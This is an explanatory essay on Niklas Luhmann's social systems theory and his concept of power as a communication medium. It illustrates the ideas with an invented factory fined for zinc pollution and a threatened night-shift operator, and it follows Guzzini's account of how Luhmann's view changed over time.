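# Luhmann's theory of power in a society without a centre, and what AI could change

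## Background: society as a network of communications

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) set out to describe the whole of modern society with one theory. In his account, society consists of communications, and modern society divides into function systems such as the economy, law, politics and science. Each system handles one problem for the whole of society in its own terms, and none ranks above the others. Luhmann treats power as one of several devices that make people likely to accept a demand.

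### Life and works

Luhmann studied law at Freiburg after the Second World War and then worked in the public administration of Lüneburg, his home town. In 1961 he took leave to study at Harvard with Talcott Parsons, then the most influential systems theorist in sociology. He left the civil service the following year and became a professor at the new university in Bielefeld at the end of the 1960s, teaching there until 1993. When asked about his research plan, he answered, "The theory of modern society. Duration 30 years. No costs." *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (*Theory of Society*) came out roughly on schedule, in 1997.

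Parsons had built his systems out of actions and let them exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings. Luhmann gave up both ideas, though not all at once. *Power* appeared in German in 1975 and in English in 1979. *Social Systems* followed in 1984, *Ecological Communication* in 1986 and the essay *Limits of Steering* in 1988. *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* ("The Politics of Society") appeared in 2000, after his death, and the English version of *Law as a Social System* in 2004. *Luhmann Reconsidered* (Leydesdorff 2009) adopts a division of his career into three stages, in which the central concept was first meaning, then, in the 1980s, the self-production of systems, and in his last years observation. *Power* was written before self-production became central, so reading it alongside the later books combines an earlier and a later version of the theory.

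The handiest guide to the vocabulary of Luhmann's mature theory is *Unlocking Luhmann* (2021), a glossary by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, three sociologists who work in his tradition. In his 1989 foreword to the Italian edition, Luhmann warned that the theory has no founding principle and that its concepts explain one another.

### Communications, and where people come in

Luhmann held that society consists of communications rather than human beings. His argument starts from his definition of communication as the unity of three selections: information, utterance and understanding. Suppose an inspector writes to the manager of a factory that the river below its outflow pipe contains too much zinc. The information is that the river contains too much zinc, one of many facts the inspector could have reported. The utterance is the act of reporting it in an official letter on a particular day,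 when the inspector could have telephoned or kept quiet. Understanding happens when the manager distinguishes the information from the utterance and treats the letter as something that somebody chose to send.

Without that distinction there is only perception. Baraldi and colleagues point out that we can hear a stomach rumble without holding the stomach responsible for a message. Understanding does not have to be correct. If the manager mistakes a friendly warning for a threat, a communication has still occurred, and his angry reply will be the next one.

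A communication vanishes as soon as it has happened, so a social system lasts only while one communication leads to another. A manager who is sent a measurement can respond to the information (is the measurement right?) or to the utterance (why write to me now?). Society is the total of all these connected communications. Luhmann held that there is now only one society, a world society, because communications connect across the globe.

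The manager's annoyance and private calculations, by contrast, lead to further thoughts of his own, and none of them passes directly into the inspector's head. Luhmann treated consciousness as a system in its own right, a "psychic system", and the living body as another. Nielsen (2024) explains in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Luhmann and law, that a human being takes part in all three kinds of system: life, consciousness and communication. But a thought counts socially only once somebody utters something and somebody else understands it. Luhmann therefore placed people in society's "environment", his word for everything outside a system's boundary.

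Placing people in the environment of society does not mean that they do not matter, though readers have often taken it that way and critics have condemned the theory as anti-humanist. A system depends on its environment at every moment, and Baraldi and colleagues state that a social system could not continue if minds stopped taking part. Nielsen adds that consciousness carries the memory of earlier communications and so shapes what anyone can sensibly say next. In *Law as a Social System*, Luhmann himself rejected "the absurd claim that law exists without society, without people". In an article on law, *Operational Closure and Structural Coupling* (1992), he remarked that his theory could bear the title "Taking Individuals Seriously". That title has some justification, because if no person is a component of society, no social system can fix what a person thinks.

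Another, deeper objection came from Humberto Maturana, the Chilean biologist whose concept of self-production Luhmann borrowed. Maturana argued that human beings produce communications, so communications cannot produce themselves. Luhmann separates what makes a process possible from what decides its next step. A conversation needs minds, but whether a remark counts as a reply depends on what the speakers have already said. This position is coherent, though it rests on a choice about how to define "produce", and a critic who counts the speaker as the producer of a sentence has no reason to accept it.

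### Double contingency and the media of acceptance

Communication between two parties begins with a problem that Luhmann, following Parsons, called double contingency. Something is contingent if it is possible but not necessary. When two parties meet, the choices of both are contingent, and each party's choice depends on the other's, though neither can observe the other's thinking. Sociologists call the two parties alter and ego. Here, alter proposes or commands, and ego accepts or refuses.

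Strictly speaking, the situation is circular: I will do what you want if you do what I want. In practice, almost any first move breaks the circle because it gives the other side something to respond to. Further moves gradually form stable expectations, which are what Luhmann meant by the structure of a social system. They narrow what is likely to happen next but do not determine it.

They also leave open whether ego will say yes. Luhmann thought communication was unlikely to succeed for three reasons. Ego may not understand, though language makes understanding more likely. The message may not reach people who are absent, a problem that writing, print and broadcasting reduce. And ego may understand the message but refuse it. In a small community where everyone speaks face to face, shared memory and pressure from those present make refusal less likely, but a letter from a stranger lacks that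 support.

Symbolically generalized media, such as money, power and truth, make it likely that ego will accept a request or claim that ego would otherwise probably refuse. When a stranger pays for the last loaf in a bakery, the hungry people behind her let her take it, even if they dislike her or think she doesn't deserve it. These media are "generalized" because they work across persons, places and occasions, and "symbolic" because participants recognise all those occasions as cases of the same thing. Acceptance here refers to what ego does next, not to a state of mind.

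Luhmann sorted the media by how participants account for the choices on each side. They may treat a choice as an action, and ascribe it to the party who made it, or as an experience, and ascribe it to the world. Baraldi and colleagues reproduce his scheme, which comes to this:

| | Ego experiences | Ego acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alter experiences** | truth, values | love |
| **Alter acts** | money, art | power |

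Money belongs in the lower left cell because the customer's purchase is an action that the others in the queue only witness. Truth belongs in the upper left because a scientific finding binds ego only if it is taken as a fact about the world and not as the researcher's wish. In love, ego acts in light of how alter sees things. In power, alter acts by giving a command, which is meant to make ego act.

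### Function systems, codes and programmes

Several of these media helped function systems to form, as money did for the economy, truth for science and power for politics. Other function systems have no such medium. Education, for instance, aims to change pupils' minds, which lie outside communication. No medium can secure that result, so education relies on regular face-to-face teaching.

A code holds each function system together. It is the two-sided distinction the system uses to sort everything it deals with: legal/illegal for law, true/untrue for science, and payment/non-payment for the economy. Because a code has no third value, a system can move quickly from one side to the other. A single negation leads from legal to illegal, but no negation leads from illegal to untrue or unprofitable. Despite these narrow terms, a code can be applied to any event. Lawyers can examine the legality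 of a scientific experiment or a love letter.

Programmes are the changeable rules that determine which side of a code applies in a given case, since the code itself does not. They include statutes and procedures in law, theories and methods in science, and prices and budgets in the economy. Legal programmes take an "if this, then that" form. For example, if the zinc concentration exceeds the limit, then the discharge is illegal. Parliament can change the limit without changing the code.

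Programmes are also where outside considerations come in. A ministry's budget can determine which questions chemists study, but it cannot make their answers true, because only the code and methods of science settle that.

Luhmann's followers disagree about how many function systems there are. In *Ten Systems*, Roth and Schütz (2015) found published lists of between five and fourteen. They propose ten: politics, economy, science, art, religion, law, sport, health, education and mass media. They count a system only if it constitutes itself by its relation to society as a whole, which excludes family, love and morality. They could not agree on the code of politics, which one wanted to define as government/opposition and the other as superior/inferior. The lists overlap heavily on law, the economy, politics and science, so arguments confined to those systems do not depend on the exact number.

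### Closure, coupling and irritation

Maturana coined the word autopoiesis for living things: a cell arises from processes inside an organism and helps to keep those processes going. Luhmann extended the term to any system that produces its own elements from its own elements. In law, for example, a judgment counts as a legal decision because it rests on statutes and earlier judgments, which are legal decisions too, and later judgments can rest on it. A newspaper may declare a factory guilty, but that does not change the factory's legal position.

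This implies that systems are operationally closed, so only a system's own operations can continue it. Luhmann meant this strictly. Baraldi and colleagues rule out "relative autonomy" because a system either produces its own elements or is not a system. Judges do take bribes in some places, but Roth and Schütz observe that people regard buying legal or political decisions as corruption. People could hardly see it that way without taking the separation of law from the economy for granted.

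A closed system still depends on its environment, since a court without money, buildings or literate staff could decide nothing. But outside events affect the system only as the system itself processes them. Luhmann called an outside disturbance an irritation. The system registers it as a departure from its own expectations and responds in its own terms. The size and direction of the response depend more on those expectations than on the force of the disturbance. For example, a small change in an interest rate can halt construction, while a dying river may leave prices unchanged.

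Some irritations recur because two systems have a lasting link, called a structural coupling, through which they affect each other without either operating inside the other. A constitution couples law and politics, taxes couple politics and the economy, and contracts and property couple law and the economy. A single communication can belong to two systems at once. When two firms sign a contract, the signature creates a legal obligation and an economic transaction. The signing is over in a moment, and afterwards lawyers connect it to other legal acts and accountants connect it to other payments.

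### A factory pays a fine

The invented case of the factory on the river can now illustrate all of these terms. This approach is close to Luhmann's own, since *Ecological Communication* examines how the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education each deal with environmental problems. Suppose the inspector's letter brings no change, the environmental agency fines the company 200,000 euros, and the company pays.

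For law, the fine is the consequence of an illegal act. The programme is the statute that sets the zinc limit, and the agency's case depends on whether the samples satisfy the rules of evidence and whether the limit applied to this plant on that date. The expense of a filter or the town's dependence on the factory for jobs matters only where a legal rule makes it relevant, for instance in setting the amount of the fine. If the company appeals, the court's ruling becomes material for the next pollution case, so legal decisions lead to further legal decisions.

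For the economy, the same fine is a payment. As Baraldi and colleagues put it, "problems appear as costs". If a filter would cost 150,000 euros a year and the company expects a fine every year, the filter is cheaper. At a fine of 50,000 euros, paying the fine is cheaper, and the company may go on discharging zinc and budget for the fines as a kind of fee. The economic code does not distinguish a penalty from a charge. The law has irritated the economy, and the economy responds in terms of prices, whatever the legislators hoped for. The coupling is often tighter than this. Nielsen recalls the example of an airline that follows safety regulations because it could lose its licence over a breach, and with the licence its income.

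In politics, government and opposition compete over the fine. A minister cites it as proof of resolve. Her opponents reply that the agency failed to act for years, or that she is driving employers out of the region. They are competing for support and office, and neither the legal merits nor the company's balance sheet decides the outcome. If the government responds by tightening the limit, the legal system's programme changes and the company's accountants have a new cost to record. The fine also involves power more directly, since the agency commands the company to pay and the company obeys.

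The zinc and people's private thoughts have no part in any of this until somebody communicates about them. If nobody measures the zinc and reports the result, it can kill fish for a decade without legal, economic or political consequences. The manager may be ashamed and the inspector may hold a grudge, but the shame becomes an economic fact only when it leads to the purchase of a filter, and the grudge becomes a legal one only when the company's lawyer alleges bias. Still, nothing would have happened without an inspector who noticed the zinc and a manager who could read.

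People who find the theory useful disagree about how literally to take the separation between these accounts. Leydesdorff argues that function systems are closed in the analytical model but not in historical events. His example is the decision to organise a school or a household in a certain way, which combines one meaning for the school's or household's earning power with another for its legal status. On his reading, the factory's fine is a single event involving law, the economy and politics, and how far these systems have separated varies over history, so researchers can try to measure it. On Luhmann's stricter reading, the systems are closed in fact, so it makes little sense to measure degrees of separation. Leydesdorff's version has the advantage that evidence could count against it, but it gives up the strict claim that only law can continue law.

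## Power as a medium of communication

Luhmann looked for power in the connection between an order and the response to it. When the environmental agency orders the company to pay 200,000 euros and the company pays, most observers would say that the agency has power and has used it. Luhmann thought this description a poor starting point for a theory because it treats power as something inside the agency that causes the payment. He took up the subject partly because colleagues such as the sociologist Renate Mayntz had accused systems theorists of overlooking power.

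Luhmann (1969) first criticised the assumptions his predecessors shared, in *Klassische Theorie der Macht* ("Classical Theory of Power"). A manuscript from the same period covers much of the same material. He presented his own theory in *Power* in 1975.

### The assumptions of the classical theory

Luhmann used "classical theory" to mean a line of thought from Thomas Hobbes through Max Weber to the American political scientists of the 1950s. Weber defined power as any chance of getting one's own way in a social relationship, even against resistance. Robert Dahl measured A's power over B by how far A could change what B would otherwise have done. In *Macht im System* ("Power in the System"), published after his death, Luhmann (2013) identified the assumptions behind such definitions. These assumptions are that power is a cause, that the future it changes is already fixed and knowable, that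 people have settled needs, that conflict is the normal case, and that power is a good someone can possess. He also found the assumption that power operates in a closed system, where its total stays constant and where it is transitive, so that whoever has power over B also has power over everyone below B.

Critics had already attacked nearly all of these assumptions, and defenders had sometimes given one up, believing the others would hold. Luhmann replied that the assumptions support one another, so an objection to one damages the rest.

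Luhmann began by questioning the idea of power as causation. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon had proposed replacing "A has power over B" with "A's behavior causes B's behavior". But every event has countless causes. The company paid because the agency ordered it to, but also because it had money in the bank, an accountant opened the letter and the bank's computers were working. Without any one of these, it would not have paid. Anyone who singles out the order as the decisive cause needs a reason, and Luhmann complained that the classical theorists gave none. People follow social conventions when they pick out causes, and they see power where they expect it. Those conventions arose because people influenced one another, so a theorist who starts from power as a cause presupposes part of what he wants to explain.

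Dahl could answer that the order need not be the only cause, and that he asks only whether the company would have paid without it. Luhmann's next objection is that an observer cannot say an order changed what ego did without knowing what ego would have done otherwise, and often there is nothing to know. Suppose a worker who has not decided whether to join a strike hears a warning from her employer and stays at work. The employer cannot tell beforehand whether the warning is necessary, and a historian cannot tell afterwards whether it had any effect. Even when opponents do have plans, they have good reasons to hide them. Luhmann also took up an argument by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz that power can protect existing conditions without producing them. It rules out deviations that nobody has yet planned, while habit and upbringing maintain the conditions. In such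 a case no one can point to a particular act that power prevented.

This objection succeeds against a theory that requires a definite answer about each individual, but it is weaker against a theory of probabilities, in which a warning might reduce the chance that an undecided worker strikes from 30 to 10 per cent. Luhmann also did not give up causal thinking entirely. *Another sociology for IR* (Guzzini, 2001), which introduces Luhmann to scholars of international relations, points out that *Power* still accepts Dahl's causal idea as a guide, though in a more abstract form. In later writings, Luhmann came to treat causation mainly as something that participants ascribe to one another when they communicate about power.

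Luhmann's objection to fixed needs is similar. If human nature settles what people want, a theorist can skip the question of how some possibilities, and not others, come to matter to them. He thought a theory of power had to answer that question.

Researchers who think of power as a possession look for the people who hold it. Mile (2021), in *How to Conceptualise Power*, reports Luhmann's objection that this search hides the conditions in the social system that make an order effective. For example, officials who followed a minister's instructions will ignore the same instructions after she resigns. In *Moć kao komunikacijski medij*, the Croatian translation of a chapter of *Power*, Luhmann still finds everyday words such as "force" and "ability" useful. They reduce a complicated relationship to a trait of one person, which spares both sides from working through the relationship every time.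 These words are therefore part of how power operates, and a theorist has to explain them.

Power is not automatically transitive. A king can command a general, the general can instruct his wife, she can instruct the servants, and the servants can bully the neighbours, but this does not let the king make the servants bully anyone. A chain of power exists only where A can direct how B uses B's power over C, and Luhmann held that this requires organisation. He added that a hierarchy works as long as its existing ranks settle disputes, but it does not help resolve disputes about the ranks themselves.

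The constant-sum view of power implies that the bureaucracy can become stronger only if parliament becomes weaker. Parsons had already criticised this view, and Luhmann agreed with him. Mile gives Luhmann's counterexample of an organisation where superiors and subordinates deal with one another more intensively and both gain power over what the other does. The constant-sum assumption is attractive because it suits certain procedures. If a parliament has a hundred seats, one party's gain must be another's loss, and the winner is easy to see. But the parliament as a whole may become more or less able to make the country follow its decisions while the number of seats stays the same. Luhmann therefore described hierarchy and the constant sum as more or less fictitious simplifications that participants use and that theorists should study without adopting.

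### Orders, refusals and avoidance alternatives

In Luhmann's 1975 theory, power makes it likely that ego will take alter's decision as a premise of ego's own action, a starting point that ego does not reopen. The company's accountant, for example, takes the agency's decision as given and pays, without asking whether the river could absorb a little more zinc. Baraldi's *Power (Macht)*, an entry in *Unlocking Luhmann*, explains why this is improbable without a special device. An order specifies what ego should do, but ego may not share alter's interests or opinions at that moment, so power has to supply the missing motive.

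Power can work this way only if both sides are free to act differently. If alter had no choice, ego would be facing a fact of nature rather than somebody's decision. If ego had no choice, ego would not need to be motivated. In Luhmann's sense, guards exercise power over a prisoner when they tell him to walk to his cell and he does, but not when they carry him there. Mile notes that the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose work on power is better known, also insisted that power and freedom go together.

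The motive comes from what Luhmann called an avoidance alternative, an outcome such as a sanction that both sides want to avoid. Alter links this outcome to the order, so that it will follow if ego disobeys. As Guzzini summarises the book, power arises when ego wants to avoid the outcome relatively more than alter does. Imposing a sanction takes time and money and loses alter goodwill, but ego has even more reason to prevent it.

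A threat also changes what ego appears to want. Luhmann's example is a young man who wishes to study and is called up to the army. He may never have thought about the army before, but the call-up makes him someone who did not want to join, and if he reports for duty he does so against his will. The order has produced the unwillingness that it then overcomes. This is hard to express in Weber's terms, which suggest that the resisting will exists before power is exercised. For Luhmann, power turns a vague situation with many possible courses into a choice between two, one in favour of alter and one against.

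Guzzini rightly calls Luhmann's book a hybrid. It defines power in terms of how two parties compare their alternatives, as in the American literature on social exchange, which starts from individuals and their preferences. It also describes power as a medium that society developed as it became more complex. The comparison of alternatives makes the theory easy to apply to two people, though Luhmann did not want to treat society as a collection of people.

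### Violence, rewards and law

The sanction supports power only while it remains a possibility. "Obey or be punished" gives ego a reason to obey until the punishment begins. Once alter punishes, the attempt to get obedience has failed. Baraldi's example is the United Nations ultimatum for Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait. The UN would have had power if Iraq had withdrawn. Iraq stayed, and the war that followed showed that the UN had no power in this matter, however strong the armies on its side were.

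Physical force also shifts work to those who use it. If a demonstrator leaves the square when the police tell her to, she chooses her own route and walks it herself, but if officers carry her to a van, they have to decide on every step. Mile reports the general claim that the more someone compels others, the more of the deciding they must take on themselves. This makes violence an inefficient way to govern large numbers of people.

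Violence nevertheless remains the ultimate threat behind political power, because almost everyone fears injury, whatever the order is about. A threat to withhold an honour, by contrast, moves only people who care about honours. A ruler who can threaten force therefore needs to know little about the motives of the people he rules. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited the revised translation in Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), describe how an established political order moves violence out of the present. It places violence in the past, as the struggle that produced the present rules, and in the future, as an event people can avoid by keeping to those rules.

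Punishing one person can strengthen power over others. If an army shoots a deserter, the rest of the regiment may follow orders more readily. Luhmann's theory can accommodate this if the claim that power ends when the sanction begins applies only to the relationship between the army and the deserter. The army no longer has power over the dead man, but its threat to the others has become more believable. Baraldi similarly locates the effect of force in what people accept afterwards, not in what it does to a body.

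Luhmann did not count rewards as a form of power. A customer who pays a baker gets somebody to do something, but she does so with money. According to Guzzini, Luhmann disagreed here with the political scientist David Baldwin, who wanted to treat rewards and punishments under one heading. Luhmann feared that power would then become indistinguishable from money or love. This argument is weak by itself, since Baldwin might accept that result. A better argument is that a successful offer has to be paid for, while a successful threat does not have to be carried out. A firm that offers a hundred workers a bonus for working nights must pay a hundred bonuses if they all accept. If it threatens them with dismissal and they all comply, it dismisses nobody and can repeat the threat next month.

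A reward can turn into a threat, however, and dismissal is the standard example. An employer's first offer of a wage belongs to the medium of money. Once the employee relies on the wage, the prospect of losing it works as a negative sanction. The sum may be the same, but the employee's expectation has changed. This can make the boundary between money and power hard to draw. For example, a manager might tell a seasonal worker whose contract ends in September that she will renew it if he works nights. He hears a threat if he had counted on the renewal, and an offer if he had planned to leave. If the manager and the worker understand the sentence differently, it is unclear which medium they are using.

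The code of power is superior/inferior. It motivates people poorly, because being inferior gives nobody a reason to accept inferiority, and on its own the distinction tends to lead to conflict. Baraldi explains that power therefore needs a second code, legal/illegal, which allows ego, the person receiving an order, to ask whether it is lawful and to accept it on that ground. Luhmann compared this with property, where people either own a thing or don't, and money adds a way for those without it to acquire it. Law similarly adds a second distinction to power, so that even the most powerful person can be in the wrong and the weakest in the right.

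This gives power to people who have little of their own. A tenant whose landlord changes the locks may be poorer and physically weaker than he is, and her neighbours may not want to get involved, but if the law is on her side she can call on the courts and, if necessary, the police. Luhmann compares this to holding a bell-pull that summons a power-holder from elsewhere. For this to work, a legal claim must be sufficient reason for the state to act, which he considered an improbable achievement that always works imperfectly. Illegal power also remains real. A scientist can disregard a false statement once she has refuted it, but a lawful government must constantly reckon with armed men who have no right to give orders.

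### A worked example: the threat of dismissal

An invented case shows how these conditions fit together. A manager at a private factory tells a machine operator to move to the night shift for a year or lose his job. Luhmann's 1975 theory readily covers private firms, although he later tied power more closely to politics in *Die Politik der Gesellschaft*. The table gives the value of each outcome in thousands of euros, compared with the operator staying on days and nobody mentioning night work.

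| Outcome | Operator (ego) | Employer (alter) |
|---|---|---|
| He works nights | −3 | +5 |
| He refuses and the employer dismisses him | −20 | −4 |
| He refuses and the employer lets it pass | 0 | −8 |

The operator dislikes night work, but unemployment would be far worse for him. The employer would have to pay 4 to find and train a replacement. Letting the refusal pass would cost it 8, because other workers would start refusing too. Both sides prefer night work to dismissal, so dismissal is an avoidance alternative for each.

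For the threat to work, the operator must prefer obeying to being dismissed, and the employer must prefer dismissing him to backing down. Both conditions hold, because the operator loses 3 by obeying and 20 if dismissed, while the employer loses 4 by dismissing him and 8 by backing down. The operator does not need to be sure that the employer is serious. If he thinks that a refusal will lead to dismissal with probability *p*, he expects to lose 20*p* by refusing, so he obeys as long as 20*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 15 per cent.

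Ego must want to avoid the sanction more than alter does, and the example suggests reading this requirement as a claim about what each side would put up with. The operator would give up his day shift to escape dismissal, and the employer would dismiss him before giving up its demand. Each compares only its own alternatives, whereas a literal reading would require a common scale for measuring two people's fears, which does not exist outside an invented table. The reading proposed here is an inference from Luhmann's wording, but an observer could check it.

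Now suppose another factory offers the operator a day job. The pay is slightly lower and the journey longer, so moving there would leave him 2 worse off than staying in his present job on days. Dismissal would now leave him 2 worse off instead of 20. Night work would still leave him 3 worse off, so he will refuse it even if he is certain that the employer will dismiss him. The manager has the same right to dismiss him as before, but repeating the same sentence will not get him onto the night shift.

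The employer's power has disappeared, and nobody else has gained it. The other factory has made the operator an offer, which belongs to money, and has given him no orders. The operator could demand a rise and threaten to leave, but with these numbers the threat would be empty, because leaving would make him 2 worse off and staying on days would leave him no worse off. If the employer still wants somebody at the machine at night, it can switch from power to money and offer him a bonus of 4. He would then be 1 better off than now, and the employer would keep 1 of the 5 that the night shift is worth to it.

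The operator could refuse all along, as the theory requires, so a defender of the constant sum cannot count refusal as a power he gained from the offer. The offer changed how much he would lose by refusing. The defender has a better case if the new job is more attractive than the old one, because the operator can then credibly threaten to resign. Even then, the employer's power falls by 20 while the operator's rises by 4. Before any offer, the employer could have imposed any burden worth less than 20 to the operator. With a better job waiting for him, it can impose none, and he can demand a rise of up to 4, the cost of replacing him. Nothing ensures that the two changes in power are ever equal.

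### How the total can grow

Luhmann held that the total amount of power can shrink or grow, so one person can gain power without another losing it. His main example is the chain of command. Suppose a minister can settle ten cases a day. If she directs twenty heads of office, who each settle ten cases in line with her policy, other people base their actions on two hundred decisions a day. Each head of office has power he would not have without her, and she can use theirs. Luhmann called such power reflexive, because its holder applies it to someone else's use of power. He concluded that chains supply more power than any single holder can exercise. In the extreme case, a political election gives all of it to voters, who cannot exercise it at all.

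Nobody at the top can use all the power a chain makes available, so people further down can use some of it themselves. The minister cannot check two hundred decisions, so the heads of office gain power over her because they can slow a project down or bring awkward cases to her desk. Luhmann thought long chains were likely to produce such counter-power, and he expected most informal power to gather at the junctions just below the top. Subordinates with enough counter-power can block orders from above, so a longer chain makes more power available but can also break in more places.

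Power also grows when an experienced subordinate does what her superior would want without being told, and asks when she is uncertain. The superior gets far more done this way than he could through explicit commands. But the subordinate also decides when to involve him, and she can burden him with questions or leave him uninformed. Luhmann counted this as real power on her side. He suspected that cooperative management had become fashionable more because superiors needed relief from some of the work of communicating than because of kindness.

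Power can also outlast the people who exercise it, once participants attach it to an office. The Legalists, who advised rulers in ancient China, had a highly abstract doctrine of power, free of moral considerations. Luhmann thought an important reason they failed politically was that they did not separate the ruler's office from his person, so their doctrine fell with the rulers who had adopted it.

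Luhmann further held that power increases with the freedom of those subject to it. More options for ego increase power as long as the sanction remains worse than obedience, but the gain is lost once ego can easily escape the sanction. A manager whose staff can only carry boxes can only order them to carry boxes. If they learn to program machines, read contracts and negotiate with suppliers, she can give orders that were impossible before, and they have more ways to disappoint her. Both sides then have more to decide. The operator's job offer also added an option, but it destroyed the employer's power because the sanction was no longer worse than obedience.

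Power can inflate or deflate like a currency. Baraldi explains that it inflates when alter demands things that ego cannot do, for instance when a ministry issues so many regulations that no small firm could comply with them all. It deflates when alter does not use the possibilities that power offers, because alter keeps resorting to force or giving in.

### Threats that misfire

A threat that ego fails to understand is harder for the theory to handle. Suppose the manager tells a new operator, who has only just learned the language, that he should "think about his future here". She means it as a threat, but he takes it as career advice. He declines the night shift, and she dismisses him. On Luhmann's account, she never had power over him in this matter. Guzzini quotes a 1981 statement that power is present only when the participants define their behaviour in terms of the medium, which the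 operator never did. The sociologist Kurt Holm, who defined power as the ability to harm someone, would have said that she had power over him throughout.

Luhmann replied to Holm that equating power with danger was adequate only for archaic societies and missed power's capacity to coordinate what people do. He is right if the question is who will run the machine tonight, because the manager's ability to ruin the operator does not put anyone on the night shift. But a trade union official wants to know who can hurt whom, and for that Holm's definition is what she needs.

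The reverse mistake is harder to classify. This time the manager offers friendly advice, but the operator hears a threat and volunteers for nights. Only the operator is guided by power. Luhmann held that a misunderstood communication is still a communication, and he counted obedience to unspoken orders as an effect of power. He would therefore probably have recognised power here too, at least from the operator's side, even though the manager did not intend to exercise it.

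In other cases there is no threat to understand or misunderstand. A manager might remove the day shifts from the rota before anyone can ask for them, so that the workers choose among night shifts and never miss the alternative. Guzzini reads the early Luhmann as accepting that power exists even where a contrary will never forms, and the argument from Bachrach and Baratz supports the same view. The 1981 statement excludes such cases, because the workers do not orient themselves by power at all. The two positions are difficult to combine, and the later one fits better with a theory that treats power as communication, though what the manager did must then be called something other than power.

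Alter can have power even when carrying out the threat would be worse for it than backing down. Suppose the operator is the only person who can run a certain machine, so that the employer would lose 15 by dismissing him but still only 8 by letting the refusal pass. The employer would then back down, and if the operator knows this, the threat has no effect. If he does not know it and puts the chance of dismissal at 30 per cent, he expects to lose 6 by refusing and 3 by working nights, so he works nights and the employer has power through a threat that it would not carry out. Luhmann's condition about avoidance therefore has to refer to the preferences that the two sides signal to each other. If it referred to their actual preferences, a successful bluff would not count as power, even though it gets the shift filled.

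Luhmann saw that threats are delicate. Alter communicates that he would prefer not to carry out the threat but is prepared to, and ego has to believe the second part in spite of the first. If ego doubts it, he may test alter, and such tests often escalate until they end in the sanction that both sides wanted to avoid. In simple conditions, alter can remove the doubt with an occasional display of strength. Luhmann thought that this fails in complex societies, where law takes over the task. When a rule sets a penalty for an act, the penalty no longer depends on how determined an individual official is.

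Ego then starts to ask whether anyone will find out. Suppose the factory dismisses every operator it catches leaving the night shift early, but catches only one in ten. The chance of dismissal is 10 per cent, below the threshold of 15, so an operator who finds the whole night as unpleasant as before will go home at midnight. Luhmann considered this change an improvement, because quietly evading a rule is more compatible with peace than openly testing a ruler's resolve.

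The change lasts only as long as officials treat a legal ground as sufficient. In August 1972, while Luhmann was writing the chapter, West German politicians of all parties distanced themselves from a lawful search of a magazine's offices that the public prosecutor had ordered, and Chancellor Willy Brandt publicly questioned it. In a footnote, Luhmann wondered what Brandt's credibility as a holder of power could now rest on. If people no longer accepted the law as sufficient reason, they would have to rely on the chancellor's good intentions or on the superior force at his disposal, and Luhmann regarded either as a step backwards.

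## How Luhmann tied power to politics

In 1975, Luhmann expected to find power throughout society, so a factory manager could serve as an example of it as easily as a minister. He wrote that a medium cannot be confined to one part of society, as if truth mattered only in science and power only in politics. Wherever people communicate, they may take into account the harm they could do each other, and this gives them influence over each other. In Guzzini's translation, he called power "a life-world based universal of social existence", which means roughly that it belongs to everyday life itself. Twenty-five years later, in *Die Politik der Gesellschaft*, Luhmann treated power as the medium of the political system and used it to explain how politics differs from other communication.

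Guzzini traced this change in his 2001 conference paper, and he thinks Luhmann gave up a good concept for a worse one. The published version, *Constructivism and International Relations* (2004), is a chapter in *Observing International Relations*, edited by Mathias Albert and Lena Hilkermeier.

### Three stages

Guzzini's account begins with the 1975 book, in which Luhmann combined a theory of media with the American practice of comparing what each party stands to lose. This was his second attempt at a theory of power. The first, the late-1960s manuscript *Macht im System*, drew more on systems theory than on communication.

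By 1981 Luhmann gave more weight to how participants attribute causes to one another, because these attributions can change the relationship itself. If everyone in a ministry believes that a certain clerk can influence the minister, they return his calls first, which gives him some of the influence they think he has. Guzzini calls this the purely communicative stage and prefers it to the others, though he admits that it is hardly a separate phase.

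Luhmann also thought that the difficulty of measuring power explains a good deal of diplomacy. Nobody can weigh two parties' alternatives exactly, so the parties rely on substitutes for power, such as a ranking, a past victory or a contract, which let them settle matters without a trial of strength. On this reading, American governments found it hard to leave Vietnam because they feared losing a reputation that served as a substitute for power elsewhere. In 1969 the political scientist Daniel Frei urged his colleagues to help politicians agree on a measure of power, which would have been one more substitute. Luhmann expected politicians to ignore whatever measure scholars proposed. He added that a true measure, if science ever found one, would destroy the substitutes and so change the reality it was measuring.

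The last stage came when Luhmann adopted the concept of autopoiesis. A closed system must distinguish its own operations from everything else, and Luhmann came to treat a system's code as the two-sided form of its medium. In *Systems theory and legal theory*, Thornhill describes a political system that constitutes itself through the code of power and applies that code to whatever bears on power. According to Guzzini, the early theory allowed a conversation to carry both money and power, whereas the later theory can connect the economy and politics only through structural coupling. This contrast is too sharp, since Luhmann also allowed a single event, such as signing a contract, to belong to two systems.

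But Luhmann did change his account of where power comes from. In 1975 he started from people's ability to harm each other, whereas in *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* he started from the closure of systems. A system that loosens its ties to its surroundings has more possibilities than it can use, and nothing outside the system chooses among them. In politics, this indeterminacy is concentrated in offices. Subjects may be certain that they will obey and still not know what the ruler will demand tomorrow. Luhmann compared power with capital because both let their holders postpone a decision.

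Even in the later theory, power can occur outside politics. The glossary entry *Power (Macht)* calls it the specific medium of the political system but adds that other systems can also use it, although it cannot reproduce itself there as it does in politics. The factory can illustrate the difference, though this reading is an inference from the entry. In politics, elections fill offices, officeholders make decisions, and voters respond to those decisions at the next election, so one exercise of power leads to another. The manager's order fills the night shift, but her right to give it comes from an employment contract, and she can enforce it only while the operator has no better job to go to. Luhmann's followers can therefore accept that the manager has power but deny that power forms a system in the factory.

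### What the narrow concept gains and what falls outside it

Guzzini argues that the concept of power shrank because Luhmann both tied power to politics and denied politics a higher rank than the other function systems. Either decision alone would have left power important. If power belonged to politics and politics ranked above the other systems, whoever controlled the state could direct the rest of society. If no system ranked above the others but power could occur in all of them, the result would resemble Foucault's view, in which power is everywhere although no sovereign holds it. Together, the two decisions make power the medium of only one of about ten systems.

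Guzzini accepts that a narrow concept of power has some merit. The political theorist Steven Lukes defined power as the ability to bring about significant consequences, and by that definition love counts as power. Broad concepts can also lead to circular explanations. If a historian infers that landlords were powerful from a law that favoured them, the historian cannot then cite their power to explain the law. Luhmann's concept avoids this circularity because it requires evidence other than the outcome, namely an order linked to a sanction that both sides would rather avoid.

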